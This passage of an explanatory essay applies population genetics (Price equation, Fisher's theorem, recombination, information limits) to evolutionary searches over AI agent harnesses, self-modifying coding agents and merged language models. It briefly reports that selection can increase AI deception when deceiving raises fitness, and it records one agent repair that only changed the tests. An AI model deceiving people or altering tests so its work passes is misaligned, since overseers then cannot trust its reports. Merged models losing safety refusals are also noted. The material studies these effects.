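Retesting can also change which method looks best. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compares two ways of finding reward signals for training agents: random search and CMA-ES, which searches with a moving cloud as FOA does. During the search, the best CMA-ES candidate scored 0.707 and the best random one 0.610. The experimenters then retested three finalists from each method, with ten fresh random starts per task instead of three. The scores of all the CMA-ES finalists fell and those of all the random ones rose, leaving the best CMA-ES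 finalist at 0.596 and the best random one at 0.632. The winner's curse would explain the falls but not the rises, and the paper suggests that the new random starts may have caused some of the difference.

The experimenters also used the retest to choose each method's final winner, so these new scores may be slightly inflated too. To avoid this, a developer needs separate tasks for guiding the search, choosing among the finalists and measuring the final choice.

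Splitting the tasks many times can make better use of a small supply. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SIREN, which is applied after the search ends. It repeatedly divides a pool of fresh questions in two, using one part to weight the surviving candidates and the other to score the weighted candidates. In one set of 44 comparisons on mathematics questions, the winner's ordinary score correctly showed whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 21 cases, while SIREN was right in 42. However, the comparison favours SIREN because the reference values follow its own weighting rule.

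Held-out tasks correct the developer's estimate of the gain more reliably than they improve the agents. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 held-out tasks removed the average bias in the reported gain and took a tenth as much testing as the loop. The typical error fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which is still as large as many real gains. They also tried loops in which the program chose a winner on half the tasks and accepted it only if it also beat the current instruction on the other half. With 16 tasks in total, these loops ended 1.6 points below loops that kept whatever scored better, a difference small enough to be chance. Using more tasks helped more in some cases. Going from 16 to 256 raised the real gain of a small model from 13.7 to 24.2 points on TREC, a question-sorting benchmark, but made no clear difference on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K.

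Luck can also slow a search down. If a harness is accepted because of a lucky score, its successors have to beat that score, and a better variant may fail to do so. Hu and Tang call this possible effect *lock-in*. To guard against it, the program in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* runs each newly accepted harness four more times and compares the next candidates with the new average. These runs use the same 48 tasks, so they correct for luck in a single run but not in the choice of tasks. Hu and Tang also tried the stronger remedy of drawing new tasks in every generation, but the final gain didn't rise. They tested this in only one setting, with three runs.

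## Does selection always raise fitness, and how fast?

Selection raises a population's average fitness when offspring are as good as their parents. In an agent search, offspring are often worse because the proposer changes them, and these changes can lower average fitness by more than selection raises it. Evolutionary biologists can separate the two effects exactly.

### The Price equation

Around 1970, George Price found that any change in a population's average splits into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives the result for any measurable trait z. In its usual form, the equation is

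Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z̄ is the average of the trait, w is the number of offspring an agent has, and w̄ is the average of w. Δz is the average difference in the trait between an agent's offspring and the agent. The covariance, Cov, is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. E is an average over the parents. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of transmission, which includes every change the proposer makes.

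In the bug-repair example, agents A, B and C repaired 8, 12 and 9 bugs, an average of 9.67. B gets two offspring, C gets one and A gets none. Exact copies would repair 12, 12 and 9 bugs, an average of 11, so the selection term is +1.33. If the offspring repair one fewer bug than their parents on average, the transmission term is −1 and the new average is 10.

The equation also covers traits that the developer never selected for. A repair cost $1 with agent A, $2 with B and $3 with C, an average of $2. Exact copies of the chosen parents average $2.33 per repair. Selection for repaired bugs made the agents more expensive because the cheapest agent also repaired the fewest bugs.

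Some critics, including Nowak and Highfield, dismiss the equation as a tautology. Frank agrees that it is true by definition, but says the same of much of mathematics. He thinks rewriting a quantity is useful if it reveals hidden relations. He also grants that the equation in its general form can't follow a population through several generations. A developer can use it to account for a finished generation, but forecasting requires further assumptions about how parents produce offspring.

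### Fisher's theorem

Ronald Fisher published his "fundamental theorem of natural selection" in 1930. It corresponds to the case where the trait in the Price equation is fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so if offspring inherit their parents' fitness exactly, the equation becomes the version that Harris derives:

Δw̄ = Var(w) / w̄

Mean fitness rises in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. A variance can't be negative, so under this assumption mean fitness never falls.

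Suppose half the agents in a large population have fitness 1 and leave one offspring each, while the other half have fitness 2 and leave two. The mean fitness is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25. The theorem gives a rise of 0.25/1.5 ≈ 0.17, to a new mean of 1.67. A direct count gives the same result, because two of every three offspring belong to the fitter type. Over the next three generations the mean rises to 1.80, 1.89 and 1.94. The gains shrink because the agents become more alike, and the mean can never pass 2, the fitness of the best agents at the start. Selection alone spreads variants already in the population, so further progress depends on new variants from the proposer.

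Now suppose that 40 percent of the fitter type's offspring fall back to fitness 1 because the proposer has broken something. Selection still adds 0.17. But the fitter type's offspring, two thirds of the total, now average 1.6 instead of 2, so transmission subtracts ⅔ × 0.4 ≈ 0.27. The mean drops from 1.5 to 1.4. If this happens in every generation, the mean falls toward 1.2. With a failure rate of 25 percent, the mean would stay at 1.5 in the first generation. With 50 percent or more, the fitter type would eventually disappear, even though it has twice as many offspring.

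Such failure rates are realistic. In Hu and Tang's experiments, most rewrites after the first failed to improve on the version they replaced. A developer can limit the damage by letting good parents compete with their offspring, because an unchanged parent has no transmission loss. GRAFT does this when it keeps the best five of seven harnesses.

Fisher did not expect mean fitness to rise indefinitely. As *The purpose of adaptation* explains, Price showed that Fisher's theorem covers only the part of the change due to selection. Fisher grouped the rest under "deterioration of the environment", and according to *Host–parasite coevolution*, he thought it could cancel the gain. *The purpose of adaptation* illustrates this with a population in which selfish individuals always do better than their neighbours. Selection makes selfishness more common, which harms everyone, so mean fitness falls.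 Something similar could happen to agents that share a database. An agent that sends more queries might finish more tasks, but if they all do this, the database slows down and they all finish fewer.

A developer avoids this problem by giving every agent the same tasks in its own sandbox, but not by ranking agents on matches against each other, because the average win rate in those matches stays at 50 percent however good the agents become.

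### Harris's endless tree

Fisher's theorem applies poorly to AIs that design their successors, because a successor may have little in common with its parent. Harris's model therefore replaces small random mutations with a tree of programs.

1. The process starts with one program. Each program proposes children, with probabilities that depend only on that program. The process never returns to an earlier program, so the tree has no end.
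2. People decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. This amount is the program's fitness. They can base it on test results or on their own judgment.
3. In each generation, the model multiplies the amount of each program by its fitness and divides the result among its children according to their probabilities.

People control the fitness function but not the designs that a program proposes. A given program always has the same fitness and the same chances of producing each child, so only the population changes from one generation to the next.

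Fitness does not always rise in this model. In Harris's simplest counterexample, each program proposes exactly one child, so the tree is a single lineage. If each child is less fit than its parent, fitness can fall to zero, and people can't prevent this by moving computing power because there is no other lineage to give it to.

With several lineages, the fittest program's lineage may still be outgrown by another. Suppose program X has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while Y has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 2. One unit of X grows to 3 units after one generation and stays there. One unit of Y remains 1 unit after one generation, then grows to 2, 4 and 8, so it overtakes X in the third generation.

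Harris measures this long-run success with the *lineage exponent*:

g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

Z(s) is the total amount of descendants that one unit of a program has after s generations. Each generation multiplies this total by the lineage's mean fitness, so g is the long-run average growth factor per generation. It is 1 for X and 2 for Y. A descendant can't have a higher exponent than its ancestor, since the ancestor's lineage contains the descendant's. If every program has an exponent, any lineage whose exponent is lower than the first program's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population. Some programs have no exponent, for example if their descendants' fitness alternates between 1 and 2 and stays at each value for longer and longer periods.

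Biologists know a similar effect as the "survival of the flattest", and Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed it. Mutations move many offspring off a high but narrow fitness peak to lower fitness, but few off a low plateau. By Harris's formula for bell-shaped peaks, with two traits, a peak of height 2 whose width equals the size of a typical mutation supports a growth factor of 0.76. A peak of height 1 that is ten times as wide supports 0.90, so selection favors the lower peak. A harness that scores well but breaks whenever someone edits it could be on a narrow peak.

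### Locked copies

Harris then looks for conditions that would make fitness rise reliably. The weaker one is that every program has at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a child at least as fit as itself. This guarantees a long-run average growth factor of at least η × f*, where f* is the upper limit of the fitness that the process can reach. The earlier population with a 40 percent failure rate has η = 0.6 and f* = 2, so its guaranteed minimum is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, exactly the level at which it settles. In other populations, mean fitness may keep going up and down.

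Harris's stronger condition is *η-locking*, which requires every program to have at least probability η of producing a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as its parent and produces only further copies of itself. He proves that if fitness also has an upper limit, mean fitness approaches f*, and nearly the whole population ends up with fitness close to f*.

The proof compares two growth rates. Suppose f* is 10 and η is 0.1. The tree contains a program with fitness above 9.5, and once that program has a locked copy, the copy's line grows by a factor of more than 9.5 in every generation. Programs with fitness of 9.5 or less grow by a factor of at most 9.5. Unlocked programs with higher fitness lose at least a tenth of their offspring to the locked group, so the unlocked group grows by a factor of at most 0.9 × 10 = 9. The locked programs above 9.5 therefore take over the population,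 and the same argument works for 9.9 or any other level below 10.

Even rare locking makes a large difference. If one in ten offspring of the fitter type in the earlier population were locked, mean fitness would approach 2 instead of 1.2.

The theorem also requires an upper limit on fitness. Without one, new programs can be fit enough to far outnumber the old locked ones, while most of the new programs' own children have fitness zero. Mean fitness then keeps reaching new highs, but a large share of the population may be useless at any given time. A developer who allocates offspring by a score between 0 and 100 percent meets this requirement.

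### From self-designing AI to a fixed proposer

Harris built the model for self-designing AI, but his proofs require only that the probability of each possible child depend on its parent alone. This condition also holds when a fixed language model reads one harness and rewrites it, so the theorem applies to step 2 of the scale. In self-design, the lineage exponent partly reflects how good an agent and its descendants are at designing, whereas with a fixed proposer it reflects how well the agent's code lends itself to improvement by that proposer.

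Locking is also easier with a fixed proposer. The developer can copy every agent's files and reserve a tenth of each generation's offspring for unchanged copies that never go back to the proposer. A self-designing AI would have to propose such a copy itself. The theorem requires the copies to keep reproducing, so an archive that only stores old agents does not satisfy it. Such an archive still lets the developer deploy the best agent found so far, which may be all the developer wants.

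The model omits much of what happens in real searches. Harris lists several omissions: communication and strategic interaction between AIs, recombination, the reuse of parts from earlier systems, and programs that adapt their designs to the current population. AgentBreeder has the last of these features, because its proposer sees the scores of earlier harnesses. The model also assigns each program one exact fitness and tracks expected amounts, whereas a search with five harnesses and a noisy test can lose its best design by chance. The theorem doesn't give the rate at which fitness rises. The maximum may be thousands of generations away, and it is only the highest fitness that this proposer can reach from this starting point. Harris also applies the model to deception, which selection increases if deceiving raises an agent's fitness.

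### Judging an agent by its descendants

A developer can't observe a lineage's long-run success in advance but can estimate it from the descendants produced so far. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) uses such an estimate to choose parents among coding agents that edit their own code. The language models' weights and the search rules stay fixed, which puts the system on step 3. It therefore tests the value of lineage scores in agents that modify themselves, not under selection alone.

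Earlier searches of this kind scored each agent mainly on its own test results. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) justifies this by treating self-modification as a coding task, so that an agent with a better coding score should also be better at improving itself. Wang and colleagues argue that agents with better coding scores are often not better at improving themselves. Suppose one agent solves 6 of 10 tasks and its two children solve 3 of 10 each, while a second agent solves 5 of 10 and its children solve 7 and 6. The first agent looks like the better parent on its own score, but the second is better when each agent's results are pooled with its children's, with 18 of 30 tasks solved against 12 of 30.

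The Huxley-Gödel Machine repeats the following steps until its budget runs out.

1. It decides whether to create a new agent or test an existing one. It creates an agent only if the number of agents is no greater than the number of tests so far raised to the power 0.6. After 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents.
2. To create an agent, it draws a random success rate for each lineage from the range that the lineage's record makes plausible. The agent with the highest draw becomes the parent and writes a modified version of itself. Lineages with few tests have a wide range, so they sometimes get a chance.
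3. To test an agent, it makes a similar draw from each agent's own record and gives the winner a single task. A weak agent therefore stops using up the test budget after a few failures.

The draws become less random as the budget runs out. Wang and colleagues also prove that a program that knew each lineage's potential exactly could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, provided that proofs use none of the budget and only the final agent counts. The proof defines potential as the expected score of a lineage's best descendant, but the real system has only the pooled score, which measures how good the descendants are on average.

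They compared it with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with SICA, which always modifies the best agent so far. All three started from the same agent and had 800 tests. One task set was 60 real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, and the other came from Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The table gives the correlation between each system's measure of a parent and the best score among that parent's descendants.

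| System | Correlation, SWE-bench / Polyglot | SWE-bench score (start: 40%) | Polyglot score (start: 20.3%) | Processor hours, SWE-bench / Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 / 0.27 | 50.0% | 25.4% | did not finish / 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 / 0.38 | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1,231 / 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 / 0.63 | 56.7% | 30.5% | 517 / 347 |

The new system scored only slightly higher, repairing 34 of 60 bugs (56.7 percent) compared with 32 (53.3 percent), a difference that could easily be luck. It saved a lot of time, but not all of the savings come from lineage scores, since it also runs many tests and modifications in parallel.

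The correlations support the main idea more directly, with two reservations. First, the figures in the table give more weight to agents with more tests. Without this weighting, the lead over SICA shrinks on SWE-bench, to 0.51 against 0.44, but grows on Polyglot. Second, Wang and colleagues calculated the correlations after the searches had ended. They left out the branch containing the best descendant, so the measure didn't include the result it was meant to predict, but it still used results from other branches that didn't exist when the search first chose the parent.

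In a larger run with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. Because the search selected agents on these tasks, SWE-bench Lite is a better check once the tasks shared by both sets are removed. On the remaining 207 tasks, the final agent scored 40.1 percent and its first ancestor 34.8 percent, a gain of 11 tasks. The improvement therefore carried over to new bugs, but this test doesn't show how much of it came from judging agents by their descendants. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a later score by Liu and colleagues of 78.3 percent on the 60-task sample, but they used a different language model, so their score doesn't show this either.

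### At most four bits per generation

The speed of selection also has a limit that doesn't depend on how fitness varies. Frank describes natural selection as a process in which populations accumulate information. In a simple search where the developer keeps one of k variants, each choice supplies at most log₂(k) bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Keeping one of 16 supplies at most 4 bits, because four such questions are enough to identify the survivor. Over 80 generations, that is at most 320 bits, or 40 bytes, about the size of a short line of code.

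If the proposer makes its changes blindly, the tests can influence the final agent's design only through these 320 bits. The rest of the design comes from the starting agent, the proposer's built-in knowledge and chance. The actual amount of information from the tests is usually below this limit. In the earlier example of 20 equally good variants, choosing the winner supplies up to 4.3 bits, but those bits only identify which variant was lucky and carry no information about ability.

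The limit on how much information selection can use per generation rises slowly with the number of variants. Testing 256 variants instead of 16 takes 16 times as many tests but only doubles the limit, from 4 bits to 8. Testing 1,280 variants in 80 generations of 16 therefore allows 320 bits, while testing them all in one generation allows only about 10. The limit is higher for rules that use more of the results. For example, it is 44 bits per generation if the number of offspring depends on the complete ranking of 16 variants. Recombination also changes the limit.

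The count excludes anything the proposer learns directly from the tests. In GRAFT's run on CRUXEval, for example, the language model wrote a repair after reading an error message in the logs, so the message influenced the next harness before the search had chosen between any variants. A thousand-character log can hold thousands of bits. Most don't help improve the agent, but a single line that shows the cause of a failure may help more than many rounds of choosing between blind changes. The 320-bit limit therefore applies to a random operator but not to a model that reads logs.

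The information used to propose changes may matter as much as the selection method. According to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), earlier self-modifying agents usually based each change on one agent's run on one task, typically a recent failure. Its system lets the agent compare several runs before writing the change.

ELITE, which Ren and colleagues describe in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, is an extreme case because it improves without selecting by task scores. An agent looks for weaknesses in its own code, writes several separate improvements and combines the compatible ones into a successor. Automatic checks reject code that doesn't run, but no candidate attempts a benchmark task during the search. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems, the score rose from 60.0 to 85.6 percent. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7 percent and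 the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3 percent, both less than two tasks ahead of ELITE. Since ELITE's choices used no information about task performance, its gain probably came from what the language model already knew about programming. The gain also depended on the automatic checks, without which performance collapsed.

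## What does recombination add?

Recombination lets one agent inherit improvements that arose in different lineages. Suppose agent B's lineage has a rule about running tests and agent C's lineage has a tool for searching code. Without recombination, no agent has both until one lineage independently produces the other's improvement. If the proposer produces the search tool once in every 50 variants, B's lineage needs 50 more variants on average to get it. C's lineage may die out in the meantime, and its tool would then be lost.

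Suppose that B and C have children together, and each child inherits each improvement independently with probability one half. Then a quarter of the children (½ × ½) have both improvements, so the developer needs about four children to get both, instead of 50 variants. This is the *Fisher–Muller effect*, which Ronald Fisher and Hermann Muller described around 1930. Brown University's *Evolution of Sex* explains it with two rare mutations that are valuable together. A sexual strain can combine them by mating, while an asexual strain has to wait for the second mutation to occur in a carrier of the first.

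The average child is no better than its parents. If each improvement adds 3 repaired bugs and both parents repair 11, a quarter of the children repair 14, half repair 11 and a quarter repair 8, so the average is still 11. Recombination also left average fitness unchanged and widened its spread in the simulations in *Genetic recombination as DNA repair* (2016). The wider spread helps because, by Fisher's theorem, selection raises fitness in proportion to its variance. Selection can't favor either of two parents with equal scores, but their children's scores have a variance of 4.5. Barton (2016) likewise says that recombination aids selection by generating variance in fitness.

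### MacKay's estimate

In *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), the physicist David MacKay asks how much information a population can gain per generation with and without sex. In his model, which he first published in 1999, a genome is a row of G bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles each generation, and the fitter half survives.

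In a population with random genomes of 10,000 bits, the average individual has 5,000 good bits, with a standard deviation of √10,000 / 2 = 50. The fitter half of a bell curve averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so if only that half survives, the survivors average 5,040 good bits. When they mate, their children keep this average, and the reshuffling restores most of the spread, so the next round of selection can add a similar amount. The gain per generation is therefore on the order of √G, where G is the number of bits in the genome. With mutation alone, MacKay found a gain of only about 1 bit per generation.

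The previous section's limit of log₂(k) bits applied to a search that keeps one of k variants. A search that keeps 8 of 16 chooses among 12,870 possible sets, which provides up to log₂(12,870) ≈ 13.7 bits per generation. Without recombination, most of that information is eventually lost, because one lineage displaces the other seven along with whatever was good in them. With recombination, the good parts of all eight can end up in one descendant. MacKay's figure of 40 good bits per generation is for large populations. A search this small could not keep gaining that many all the way to a perfect genome, because its selection still provides at most 13.7 bits per generation.

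*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) rejects MacKay's estimate. Worden had derived a limit of log₂(N/2) bits per generation for parents with N offspring, with or without sex. That gives 3 bits for 16 offspring, while MacKay's formula allows about 10,000 for a genome of 10⁸ bits. Worden's main objection is to treating fitness as a sum. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell works only if every enzyme in it works, so the enzymes' contributions multiply, and one zero makes the whole product zero. He also objects that MacKay counts good positions in the genome rather than the design information expressed in the organism.

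A simulation complicates Worden's case. The blog post *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* made the same 3-bit argument, but its addendum reports that a simulated population did not match the post's result. That population had random recombination, four children per couple and survival of the top half. The dispute is about how independently the parts of a genome contribute to fitness. In agents, this varies from part to part. A test-running rule and a search tool probably help independently, but the steps of a workflow may depend on each other as much as Worden's enzymes do.

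### Parts that work only together

Suppose one parent writes answers in a structured format and has a checker that reads this format, while the other writes plain text and has a checker for plain text. If children inherit the format and the checker independently, half of them get a mismatched pair and fail every task. With five parts that all have to match, only 2 children in 32 work. Geneticists call this dependence between parts *epistasis*.

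*Automatic Observation Rendering (AMORE) I. On a synthetic stellar population's colour-magnitude diagram*, which uses a genetic algorithm in astronomy, cites an estimate that crossover produces children less fit than their parents about 75 percent of the time. Its remedy is to have each pair of parents produce more children, for example seven on average, and keep the best two. This requires many more evaluations. It also makes the benefit of recombination harder to measure, since testing seven candidates and keeping two would help even if the candidates were produced by mutation alone.

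John Holland, who developed genetic algorithms in the 1970s, attributed their success to *building blocks*, small groups of parts that work well together. Selection multiplies the blocks, and crossover assembles them into larger ones. For this to work, a block has to survive crossover. If crossover cuts a row of 100 parts at one of the 99 possible places, chosen at random, it splits a block of five neighbouring parts about 4 percent of the time (4/99), but it always separates two parts at opposite ends of the row.

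In the early 1990s, Melanie Mitchell, Stephanie Forrest and Holland himself tested the idea on problems designed to suit it, which rewarded complete blocks. A simple hill-climber, which flipped one bit at a time and kept any result that wasn't worse, needed about a tenth as many evaluations as the genetic algorithm. When a good block spread through the population, the useless bits beside it spread too and displaced good blocks elsewhere. Terry Jones later proposed crossing each parent with a randomly generated partner as a control. If the search does just as well, crossover is only acting as a large mutation. *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution*, by Andrews and Salzberg, generalises MacKay's models to study when genetic algorithms beat hill-climbing.

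### Averaging and sorting in Gilestro's model populations

The biologist Giorgio Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, applies population genetics to models that train on each other's output or merge their weights. He tested the ideas first in an exact simulation, then in small neural networks and finally in language models. (Claude models wrote the code, ran the experiments under his direction and drafted the paper.)

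A model that learns only from samples of its parent's output gradually loses whatever was rare in them. In one experiment, an image network learned to draw 30 kinds of handwritten digit, and each successor learned only from its predecessor's drawings. After 15 generations, only one kind was left. Adding about 10 percent real digits in each generation preserved all 30. In the simulation, the diversity preserved depended on the number of real samples rather than their share. Ten per generation kept about 95 percent of the original diversity, whatever the size of the training set.

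A second parent could also restore what one lineage has lost, depending on how the developer combines the parents. Suppose one parent in four has a rare skill and shows it in 0.4 percent of its outputs, and the child learns from 25 outputs.

- If the child learns from one parent chosen at random, it has a ¼ chance of getting the right parent and then a 9.5 percent chance of seeing the skill, or 2.4 percent overall.
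- If it learns from the average of all four parents, the skill is certain to be in the mixture but makes up only 0.1 percent of it. The child's chance of seeing it is 2.5 percent.
- If the developer keeps the skill at the strength it has in the best parent, the chance is 9.5 percent.

Gilestro proves that, for skills this rare, averaging therefore cancels the benefit of having several parents. For more common skills, averaging is safer than choosing one parent at random. He compares averaging to blending inheritance, the idea that children are a mixture of their parents. In 1867, Fleeming Jenkin argued against Darwin that blending would halve any rare advantage at each mating. The third method preserves the full advantage, as genes do, but the developer needs a reliable test of which parent is best at each skill.

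### Merging the weights of language models

Developers more often average the models' weights than their outputs. Gilestro trained three specialists, one each on list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. Each added its own *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, to a shared frozen Qwen2.5 model. Gilestro then merged the specialists by averaging their adapters. On easy tasks, the merged models with a 0.5-billion-parameter base answered 65 percent of the questions correctly, against 59 percent for the best specialist. With a 7-billion-parameter base, they scored 87 percent against 81 percent. This improvement over every parent is the Fisher–Muller effect in model weights.

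On hard tasks, the average lost its advantage over the best specialist, and both scored 41 percent with the larger base. Sending each question to the specialist trained for it scored 50 percent. Such *routing* preserves each specialist's full skill, but the developer has to store all the specialists and identify the right one for each question. Gilestro expects routing to help most when averaging would lose much of the specialists' skill, and he found the same order of results with a second base model. Each condition had three to five training runs.

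In the longest experiment, three lineages of language models learned the same six skills in different orders over six generations. The base model and the merging rule stayed fixed, and only the adapters changed. Each generation trained on 300 examples of a new skill and 150 of old ones. The table gives the final accuracy over all six skills.

| Merging rule | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 80% |
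| Merge with another lineage in every generation | 27% |
| Merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations back | 66% |
| Merge only when the result beats the unchanged parent | 79% |
| Merge through generation 2, then stop | 79% |
| One model learns all six skills alone | 80% |

Merging helped at first, while lineages could still gain new skills from each other. The lineages that merged only when it helped led the unmerged ones by 68 to 60 percent, but the lead was gone by the end. Recombination made learning faster without raising the final level. This fits the Fisher–Muller effect, because every lineage was going to learn every skill anyway. Gilestro expected selection to make the early lead last, so he added a rule that replaced the worst lineage with a copy of the best. The lead still did not last, and the unmerged lineages finished at 80.4 percent, compared with 79.3 percent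 for those that merged only when it helped.

### When two models can no longer merge

Gilestro attributes failed merges to the parents having learned conflicting conventions. He trained pairs of small image classifiers on the same images but relabelled some classes for one classifier in each pair. As the share of relabelled classes rose, the accuracy of the merged network fell from 97 to 3 percent. Two networks can also average badly simply because their internal units may be in a different order. When Gilestro corrected for this, the problem almost disappeared for networks trained separately on the same task, but the correction made almost no difference for those with conflicting labels.

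Merging did not suffer in this way when networks grew apart without learning conflicting things. In another test, two networks each learned classes the other lacked, for up to 6.4 times as long as their shared initial training. Each scored about 50 percent alone because it had forgotten the other's classes, but the network made by averaging them scored 95.5 percent. Language models gave a similar result. When two specialists learned opposite answers to requests such as "sort this list" that didn't specify a direction, the merged model scored between 2 and 16 percent on these requests across three training runs, while each parent scored 23 to 25 percent. Specialists in unrelated skills merged better after longer training.

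Biologists speak of reproductive isolation when two populations can no longer have healthy offspring. In Gilestro's experiments, it arose only when he taught the models contradictory answers, so the experiments don't show that lineages left alone will become incompatible. Conflicting conventions also don't fully explain the collapse to 27 percent in the six-generation experiment. Two of the six skills required different formats for the same kind of answer, "yes/no" and "1/2". When Gilestro delayed this pair until the last two generations, the lineages that always merged collapsed before reaching it. He concludes that conflict determines how much damage a merge does, while something that grows with the generations determines when that damage stops being repaired. This might be the age of the adapters or the number of skills they hold, but he couldn't separate the two.

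A developer can test for conflict before merging by giving both parents the same questions and counting how often their answers differ. Across 39 pairs of specialists, this count correlated at 0.45 with the accuracy lost in the merge, while the distance between the parents' weights had no detectable relation to that loss. The count leaves much of the loss unpredicted, so the merged model still needs its own tests.

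### Evolutionary merging and unsafe parents

In *evolutionary merging*, a search program varies how much of each parent model goes into the mixture, tests the resulting models and keeps the best recipes. Takuya Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI used it to combine a Japanese language model with models trained for mathematics in English, producing a model that solves mathematics problems in Japanese. The offspring's weights differ from any parent's, even though no model rewrites itself and the program that proposes recipes can stay the same throughout. Gilestro cites work showing that a pool of merging models stagnates after several generations as its members grow alike, which one would expect because recombination relies on differences between parents.

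Merging can also pass on bad traits. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud et al., 2024) tested several popular merging methods and found that an unsafe parent can make the merged model unsafe, even when other parents have had safety training. The merged models were safer when the data used to set the merging proportions included safety examples.

Gilestro's results suggest a reason, although he didn't test safety. If one parent refuses a dangerous request and the other complies, they have conflicting conventions, and the merged model can't follow both. If only one of four parents has learned to refuse, averaging also shrinks the weight changes that produce the refusals. A fitness score based only on mathematics would not reflect this loss. The developer therefore has to test the merged model on harmful requests, however its parents responded to them. This also matters outside planned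 searches, because people merge public models from many sources without coordinating.

### Recombining harnesses through their logs

Harnesses are programs, so a developer could copy a file from one agent into another. Many recent systems instead let an agent learn from another lineage's test runs. *Mendel Gödel Machine* describes a system that builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine and is also on step 3 of the scale. The system has three ways of making a new version.

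- *Clonal mutation* shows the agent one of its own failed runs.
- *Reaction-norm mutation* shows it two of its own runs on different tasks, so that it can look for a common fault.
- *Cross-lineage hybridization* shows it a failed run together with another lineage's run on the same task.

The second run narrows down the possible causes. Suppose the same fault caused two tasks to fail, one that depends on parts 1 to 4 of the harness and another that depends on parts 3 to 6. The first failure alone could come from any of four parts, but the two together leave only parts 3 and 4. If another agent has solved the task, comparing the two runs narrows the search in a similar way. In hybridization, the agent then writes its own version of whatever worked instead of copying code, so the child inherits its program from one lineage and an idea from another.

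The new system and the older Huxley-Gödel Machine started from the same agents, and each had 200 tests and 24 new versions. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the new system's score rose from 68.3 to 78.3 percent, and the older system's rose to 73.3 percent. On Polyglot, the new system's score rose from 50.8 to 93.2 percent, and the older system's rose to 77.9 percent. On SWE-bench Pro tasks that the search had never used, the new system's Polyglot agent improved from 16.7 to 26.7 percent, while the older system's agent fell to 13.3 percent.

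*Mendel Gödel Machine* also reports Polyglot scores with each new operator removed. The system scored 79.7 percent without reaction-norm mutation and 74.6 percent without hybridization. Removing hybridization lowered the score by almost 19 points, but this drop is not a reliable measure of what recombination adds. The version without hybridization did worse than the Huxley-Gödel Machine, even though it had the same clonal mutation plus reaction-norm mutation. Either reaction-norm mutation does harm on its own or scores vary widely between searches, and the paper acknowledges that its budget allowed few repeated searches. The two reduced versions differ by only about three tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether a second run from another lineage is more useful than a second run from the same one.

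*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) selects a group of parents instead of one. The parents share their task records and earlier modifications, so each child can draw on the whole group's experience. With the same number of evolved agents, it reported 71.0 percent on SWE-bench against 56.7 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 88.3 percent against 68.3 on Polyglot. The paper attributes the gains to better workflows and tool use, which also helped when the experimenters switched to other language models. It adds that working agents can guide the repair of broken ones. Other searches combine designs more directly. HarnessBank draws harnesses from a pool, and DarwinX recombines lineages.

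### What the population can solve and its best member can't

*The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a population's success a search fails to combine in a single agent. It compares the best agent's score with *population coverage*, the share of tasks that at least one evolved agent has solved. In one run of Group-Evolving Agents, the population had solved 9 more of the 60 tasks than its best agent, a gap of 15 percentage points.

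Some of this gap is due to chance. In the main Polyglot run, the agent selected by Group-Evolving Agents attempted the same 60 tasks five more times. It solved 92 percent of them on average, but solved every task at least once. Repeated attempts alone therefore put a single agent's coverage 8 points above its average score. Twenty identical agents would also show a gap, even though they would have no differences to combine.

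In *population-centred evolution*, the method Yan and colleagues propose, a fixed outside model reads the records of all earlier agents on one task. It writes an observation of at most 60 words and may name up to three files to inspect. A program adds a count of the outcomes. The outside model then uses this summary to diagnose one parent, and the self-modification step edits a copy of that parent's harness. The weights stay frozen, and the files that run the evaluation are off limits.

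On one bug report, for example, 6 of the recorded repairs were correct, 10 were empty and 1 changed only the tests. Earlier agents had tried to fix the empty repairs by allowing more attempts, with inconsistent results. The diagnosis was that the parent could finish without checking whether it had produced any repair, and the child received such a check.

Yan and colleagues compared the method with Group-Evolving Agents, using the same models and the same number of generations. The method's average best score was higher, at 75.0 percent against 70.0 on SWE-bench and 99.4 percent against 85.6 on Polyglot. The gap between the population and the best agent was smaller, at 10.0 points against 14.2 on SWE-bench and 0.6 against 14.4 on Polyglot. The method also used 36 percent fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) on SWE-bench and 59 percent fewer on Polyglot. Its advantage was smaller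 on new tasks, where it solved 102 of 140 SWE-bench tasks against 98, and 160 of 165 Polyglot tasks against 149. With only two or three searches per method, the SWE-bench result is less certain than the Polyglot result.

### Recombination or better diagnosis?

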